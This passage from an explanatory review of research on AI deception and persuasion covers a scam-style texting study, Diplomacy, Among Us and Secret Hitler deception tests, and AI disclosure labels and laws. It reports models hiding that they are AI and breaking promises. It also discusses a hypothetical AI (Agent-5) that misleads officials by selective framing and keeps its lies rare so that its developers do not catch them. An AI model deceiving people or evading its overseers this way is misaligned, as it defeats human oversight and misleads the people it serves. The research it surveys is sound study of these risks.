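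The researchers then tested whether an AI could do that part of the job. They told 22 people that the study was about how people make friends online. For seven days, each person texted two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each. One partner was human and the other was a system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Software broke up the AI's messages, added typos and delayed its replies. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

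In *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026), participants gave the AI an average trust score of 3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.31 for the human. They also sent the AI most of their messages, and one called talking to it "almost addictive". Of the 22 participants, 46% installed the AI's app and 18% the human's.

Those percentages represent about ten and four people. Chance alone would produce a gap that large 3% to 18% of the time, depending on how many people agreed to both requests. The requests also differed. The AI asked people to try an app it said it had written, while the human recommended a puzzle game, and people may be more willing to do a friend a favour than to take a friend's recommendation. The result for trust is statistically stronger.

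Greenberg describes the human partners as experts in romance scams, but Gressel and colleagues say that they came from a university and had six hours of training. The researchers expect real scammers to do better. All 34 scam insiders whom the team asked about AI used ChatGPT in their work, mostly to translate and polish messages, but none reported that AI ran whole friendships. The main reason was that trafficked workers were still cheaper.

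The AI kept up its false identity well. Only one participant concluded without help that a partner was an AI. Others had doubts but accepted its excuses, even after it forgot a name or introduced itself twice. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it.

The texting study resembles Agent-5's strategy more closely than the quiz does. The AI was good company and asked for nothing for almost the whole week, then made one request that served its hidden purpose. Its participants had less deception to detect than the quiz-takers, who had several chances to catch Claude lying. However, installing an app is a small favour, and a week is short compared with the months in which officials rely on Agent-5.

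### Broken promises in Diplomacy

Researchers also study deception in games that reward it. Diplomacy is a board game, usually for seven players, about conquering Europe. Each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs and then reveal their moves simultaneously. They need allies to capture the cities that determine who wins, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises. According to *Should I Trust You?* (2025), deception is crucial to winning.

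In 2022 Meta's CICERO became the first AI to play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, at a level competitive with people. In an online league it finished in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. Meta trained it to write messages that matched its planned moves, but it could change its plans after sending a message. It could therefore break its word to a human ally without having sent a message that was false at the time.

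Later tests usually have language models play each other. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software that lets any language model play Diplomacy, and reports how often models kept their promises. Models broke 60–78% of their promises to support an ally's move or join an attack. They more often kept promises to defend or stay neutral, which limited them less. The researchers read this as a sign that models understand what they would give up by keeping each promise.

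A clumsy player would also produce this pattern, because a player can keep a promise to stay neutral by doing nothing, while supporting an ally requires the right order at the right moment. Counting broken promises doesn't distinguish lies from mistakes or changes of plan. To identify lies, researchers would need to know what the model intended when it made each promise.

### Impostors in Among Us and Mafia

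Among Us is a video game set on a spaceship. Most players are crewmates, who win by finishing their tasks or voting out every impostor. The impostors pretend to work while killing crewmates, and they win once there are as many impostors as crewmates. At meetings, players discuss whom they suspect and vote on whether to eject someone.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, had language models play a text version and gave each one a "Deception Elo". This adapts the rating system used in chess, in which a player rated d points above an opponent should win a share

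1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their games, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64%. According to their summary of *Among Us*, the leading models win more because they are better at deceiving, not because they are better at detecting deception.

A larger study, *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026), found otherwise. It ran more than 8,700 games with 21 models and recorded each player's beliefs at fixed points in every meeting, which showed whether an impostor had misled anyone as well as whether it had won. Crewmates' ratings correlated strongly with their skill at spotting impostors (0.81). Impostors' ratings correlated only weakly with how well they misled the others (0.22) and somewhat more with how long they survived (0.47). With about 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 could easily be chance.

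Larger models were better at detecting deception but not at deceiving. The strongest commercial models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were hardly better at deceiving than smaller versions from the same companies. All 21 models scored below zero on Mirakhor's measure of deceptive success when they played copies of themselves.

Mirakhor's evidence is better on this point because a record of beliefs is closer to what deception means, while a win can have many causes. It also fits a third study, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026), which found that in about 1,100 games, models mostly gave vague or evasive answers and seldom lied outright, and that deceiving rarely helped them win.

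Older evidence points the other way. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites *Hoodwinked*, a 2023 study of a similar game, which found that stronger models deceived better, mainly because they were more persuasive in discussion. The weaker models of that time may have struggled to argue coherently, as the smallest models did in the experiments on single political messages. If so, models' ability to deceive improved quickly as they became competent and more slowly after that.

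In all these games the victims were other models. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao and Vats, 2026) compares AI deceivers with human ones in Mafia, a party game in which a secret minority kills players by night and everyone votes by day on whom to eliminate. Kao and Vats ran 35 games between copies of GPT-4o, then asked GPT-4 Turbo to identify the mafia from the transcripts. GPT-4 Turbo did worse on these games than on games between people, and they conclude that AI players blend in better.

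But the test didn't measure whether anyone in the game was fooled, and a transcript can be hard to judge for reasons other than skilful lying. For example, twelve copies of the same model would write alike, which would hide the guilty ones even if they lied badly.

### From games to politics

Among Us players expect one another to lie. With two impostors among seven players, each crewmate knows from the start that any other player has a one in three chance of being an impostor. An official has much less reason to suspect an AI adviser that has been useful for months, so the games could understate how easily an AI would deceive someone in government.

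Lying is riskier in politics, though. An impostor who gets caught loses one game and starts the next with a clean record, while Agent-5 has a single reputation across every office that uses it. If each lie had a 1% chance of being exposed, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 lies would be. To have a 90% chance of keeping 1,000 lies secret, Agent-5 would need to limit the risk of exposure to about 1 in 10,000 per lie. In the quiz, a single failed lie cut Claude's influence by about half.

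Agent-5 can reduce this risk by rarely lying and instead choosing which facts to present and hiding its motive. Games like Among Us don't test either tactic well, because players mostly argue about who was in which room rather than write long briefings that are accurate but leave out the best option. Skill at playing the impostor is therefore weak evidence, in either direction, about how well a system could mislead a government.

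### Able to deceive, but inclined to?

In nearly all of these experiments, the motive to deceive came from people. Software assigned Claude the wrong quiz answers to argue for, and the scam researchers told their system not to reveal that it was an AI. The Reddit case is less clear because the draft doesn't say whether the researchers asked for the false identities. The models' readiness to lie there impressed Linch, but they may have been following instructions.

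*The Secret Agenda* (2025) comes closer to testing whether models are inclined to deceive. It adapts Secret Hitler, a party game in which a hidden group of fascists tries to take power, and places a model in the sixth round as the fascist leader. The other players demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but the next president can pardon a liar. The model will probably lose if it tells the truth and may win if it lies. This incentive was enough to trigger lying. But Secret Hitler is a game about lying, and a model that lies in it may still be honest in other settings, such as when reporting a patient's test results.

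Newer models show some reluctance to deceive, but it is easy to overcome. Gressel and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, while each was playing a human, whether it was an AI. None admitted it. Greenberg reports that when the team repeated the test in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro still never admitted it, but ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did when the questioner said that using AI to deceive people was unethical. When simply asked, ChatGPT admitted it less than half the time and Claude never did.

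Anthropic replied that Claude Opus 5 had responded appropriately in 97% of the company's own simulated romance scams. The researchers think this figure probably covers conversations in which the scammer asks for money, not the friendly stage they studied.

These models were following an operator's instructions, whereas Agent-4 deceives the company that built it in pursuit of its own goals. A test of that kind of deception would give a model something to gain by misleading its developers without permission, and good reason to think nobody would notice.

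Researchers running such a test would also need a reliable way to recognise deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that probes of a model's internal activity detected deception extremely well, even in settings unlike those they were trained on. But *The Secret Agenda* concludes that current safety tools cannot detect strategic lying. Even a reliable method would be no use if the AI being tested had supplied it, as Agent-5 does in AI 2027.

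## Disclosing and detecting AI authorship

In the scam experiment, only one of 22 people worked out without help that they had spent a week texting an AI. Lawmakers have tried to prevent this kind of deception by making companies tell people when they are dealing with an AI. But most experiments suggest that telling people this doesn't make them harder to persuade unless they also learn what the AI is trying to do.

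### Labels on written messages

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved support for the policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale.

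Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.1 points more than those who saw no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0) and 1.0 point less than those who saw the human label (−2.9 to 0.8). Either gap could easily be chance. Most readers noticed and believed the labels, including 95% of those shown the AI label and 89% of those shown the human one. Only older people seemed to react worse to the AI label than to the human one.

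The researchers collected these data in 2024, on topics about which few people have firm views. The label "expert AI model" is also flattering, and a plainer one might have a larger effect. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Ji and Zhang found that the label "AI-written" made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this.

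### Why trust can fall without persuasion falling

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that AI labels made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects. In *From AI labels to trust*, viewers thought labelled AI videos were less authentic, but the labels didn't directly change their trust in the videos or their willingness to share them.

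An AI label can lower trust in an author without measurably reducing persuasion, because people can accept a good argument from a source they don't much trust. Suppose an article moves its readers 10 points, 8 because the argument makes sense to them and 2 because they trust the author. A label that cuts trust by a tenth would reduce the 2 points by 0.2 and leave the 8 unchanged. Researchers could easily measure the fall in trust. But Gallegos and colleagues designed their experiment to detect a difference of 3 points, and they would have needed about 225 times as many participants to detect one of 0.2.

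Readers also can't tell from a label which claims are false. The Debrief describes a study in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible.

### Arguing less with a machine

Labeling a conversation partner as an AI may change how much people answer back. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments that he and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a partner who took the opposite side. The researchers told some participants that the partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. A language model wrote all the partner's replies, so the groups differed only in what they believed about their partner.

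People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They used words such as "but" and "however" less often and gave fewer reasons for their own view. In pilot studies, people said that an AI has no real opinions or that its position is fixed, so participants probably saw little point in trying to persuade one. Arguing makes people think of reasons for what they already believe, which hardens their views. This probably happened in the earlier debates against GPT-4.

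The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it. It also shrank when participants read a message they couldn't answer. This last result may explain why labeling written messages as AI-generated has so little effect, since readers can't argue with such messages, whoever wrote them.

Tomaino's account doesn't give the size of the effect, and other experiments don't show the effect. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that GPT-4o weakened conspiracy beliefs whether the researchers presented it as an AI or as an "expert". According to the review of health misinformation, a study of 554 people by Ballot and colleagues found that conversations about COVID-19 conspiracy theories worked better when people thought their partner was human.

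These results may differ because participants imagined different kinds of people. Few people expect to change an expert's mind, but arguing with another volunteer about exercise seems worthwhile. If so, telling people that a chat partner is an AI could make them slightly easier to persuade when they would otherwise have assumed it was an ordinary person. Disclosure rules are mainly meant to cover that situation.

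### Disclosing what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two kinds of disclosure. They had 1,500 British adults chat with a GPT-5.6 model about one of 60 policies from the *Science* experiments. The model had instructions to persuade with facts and to hide that goal. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card and a permanent banner stating that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same banner and card, but the card also quoted the model's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

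| Disclosure | Average shift towards the AI's side (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the model's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no difference, probably because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98–99% said afterwards that they had been, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

The instructions cut the shift by about half. People who had read them argued back more, which fits Tomaino's explanation, and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties for it. They didn't leave early, but the researchers required at least two rounds of messages. In ordinary life, some people would close the window as soon as they saw the card, so disclosure might reduce a chatbot's influence by more than half.

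The experiment doesn't show which part of the card worked. An order to hide one's purpose would put almost anyone on guard, so a card that mentioned only the purpose might do less. A milder warning did help in a study of 3,208 Americans, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). The warning told people that language models can have motives besides accuracy, can be prompted to persuade, and may present one side selectively. It reduced the change in people's views by 48% (interval 37% to 59%) and had no clear effect on general trust in AI. Also telling some participants which side their chatbot would argue didn't help them any further.

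Orchinik and Rand got the 48% figure by averaging the percentage reductions across many topics and conditions. Averaged in points, the reduction was 2.1, only a quarter of the 8.4 points by which people without a warning typically shifted. The warning clearly worked on either measure, but the British study is better evidence that disclosure can halve an AI's influence.

### Warnings about flattery

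Warnings did much less against an AI that took the user's side. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. The banner above the chat had four versions. One was blank, one said that the chatbot was an AI, one warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one added to that warning that such agreement can harm relationships.

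The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less and think it less objective. But people who saw them were about as sure they had been in the right, and about as unwilling to apologise or make amends, as people who saw no banner. The study rules out strong protection, but its intervals leave room for a small benefit.

The chatbots in Orchinik and Rand's experiments mostly argued against what people already thought, which gave people who had been warned something to resist. Someone whose adviser agrees with them has no reason to argue. This is only a guess at the reason for the difference, and one result counts against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that disclosure worked better on people who initially opposed a policy. But people may defend their own conduct more strongly than their view of a policy.

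### Spotting AI without a label

Gallegos and colleagues gave some readers an AI-written message without telling them who wrote it. Of these readers, 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure.

People are better at detecting AI in conversation when the operator doesn't try to disguise it, as in the British study and the debates against GPT-4. They seem to recognise the usual style of a chatbot. But an operator can change that style, as the scam researchers did, and Simon says AI systems are getting good at passing as human in extended conversations.

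Software detectors look for statistical patterns in word choice, and a short post contains few words to analyze. An operator with access to a detector can also rewrite a message until it passes. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because it wasn't accurate enough.

Even an accurate detector can flag more people than AI accounts if AI accounts are rare. Suppose AI runs 200 of a forum's 10,000 accounts, and a detector catches 90% of the AI accounts but wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. If the forum banned every flagged account, it would ban 180 AI accounts and 490 people, so only 27% of the bans would be correct.

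Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would make 65% of the flags correct. A large enough rise in the number of AI accounts would help more. If AI ran half of the accounts, about 95% of the original detector's flags would be correct. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, so false flags may become a smaller share of the total, even as the larger problem of AI-written posts gets worse. Checking several posts from each account also helps, but less than one might expect, because a person who writes like a chatbot will set off the detector repeatedly.

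A detector also can't distinguish an AI campaign's posts from those of a person who used a chatbot to tidy up their own opinion. For a platform trying to stop covert influence, who controls an account matters more than whether AI wrote its posts.

### Account checks and provenance

Platforms can therefore check accounts as well as text. They can ask for a phone number, a payment card or an identity document, limit how many accounts one person can open, and look for coordinated posting. These checks make it expensive to run thousands of false identities. They do little against one verified person who pastes in an AI's arguments, and they require ordinary users to give up some privacy. The secret Reddit experiment would also have been hard to catch this way, because a small team needed only a few accounts.

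Provenance methods attach a record of origin to the content itself. A camera or an AI image generator can add a signed record that a platform reads and displays. Text is harder to label because copying it into a message box removes any attached record. A developer can instead hide a watermark in the pattern of words a model chooses, but rewriting the text weakens the watermark, and people who run an open model on their own computer can leave it out. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a human wrote the text, although readers may assume it does.

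### Legal duties to disclose

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The article also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Those who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

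The United States has no general federal disclosure rule. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that Congress passed neither of two labelling bills introduced in 2023. Since 2019, California has banned bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A newer Californian law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots. *When AI admits its flaws*, a study of advertising, reports that South Korea also has disclosure requirements and that Meta applies an "AI info" label on its platforms.

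These rules mostly concern what a system is. The EU's separate regulation on political advertising goes further. It requires advertisements to be labelled as political, to name their sponsor, and to explain how their audience was chosen if personal data was used. That regulation doesn't cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest it as a model for rules that would. They want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit, because operators write the disclosures and may not be truthful. Campaigns are also unlikely to volunteer a disclosure that halves their influence and makes voters like them less.

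### What disclosure would change in AI 2027

Every official who talks to Agent-5 knows that it is an AI, so a label would tell them as little as the banner told the British participants. The officials don't know Agent-5's aim, and the disclosure that worked in the experiment has to be written by someone who does. OpenBrain believes that Agent-5 serves the company. It could honestly publish every instruction it has given Agent-5, and an auditor could confirm the list, without either learning about the goals that Agent-4 built into Agent-5. Officials might then trust Agent-5 more.

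A general warning doesn't have this weakness, since the one Orchinik and Rand tested worked without naming the AI's side. But the officials in the scenario have already had a stronger warning, in the leaked memo about Agent-4. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that warnings may weaken as people get used to them, and Agent-5 talks with the officials every day for months, so the memo's effect could wear off. Agent-5 also mostly recommends what officials are already inclined to do, so it is more like the flattering chatbot than the campaigning one.

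Tomaino's results suggest giving officials the job of changing Agent-5's mind, so that they argue rather than listen. This would probably help for a while, but an AI that understood the exercise could deliberately lose a few arguments.

Disclosing an AI's purpose would matter more in the slowdown ending, because OpenBrain secretly instructed Safer-4 to improve people's opinion of AI, and a law could make the company publish those instructions. The chief executive in Kastner's story also knows what his AI is for, but he would lie about it, so enforcing a disclosure rule would require auditors who can find a hidden loyalty in the AI.

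Labels on AI-written documents could still be useful. Judging by the experiments, a label wouldn't make a memo less convincing, but it could show a minister that an AI had drafted the matching advice they received from an aide and a think tank.
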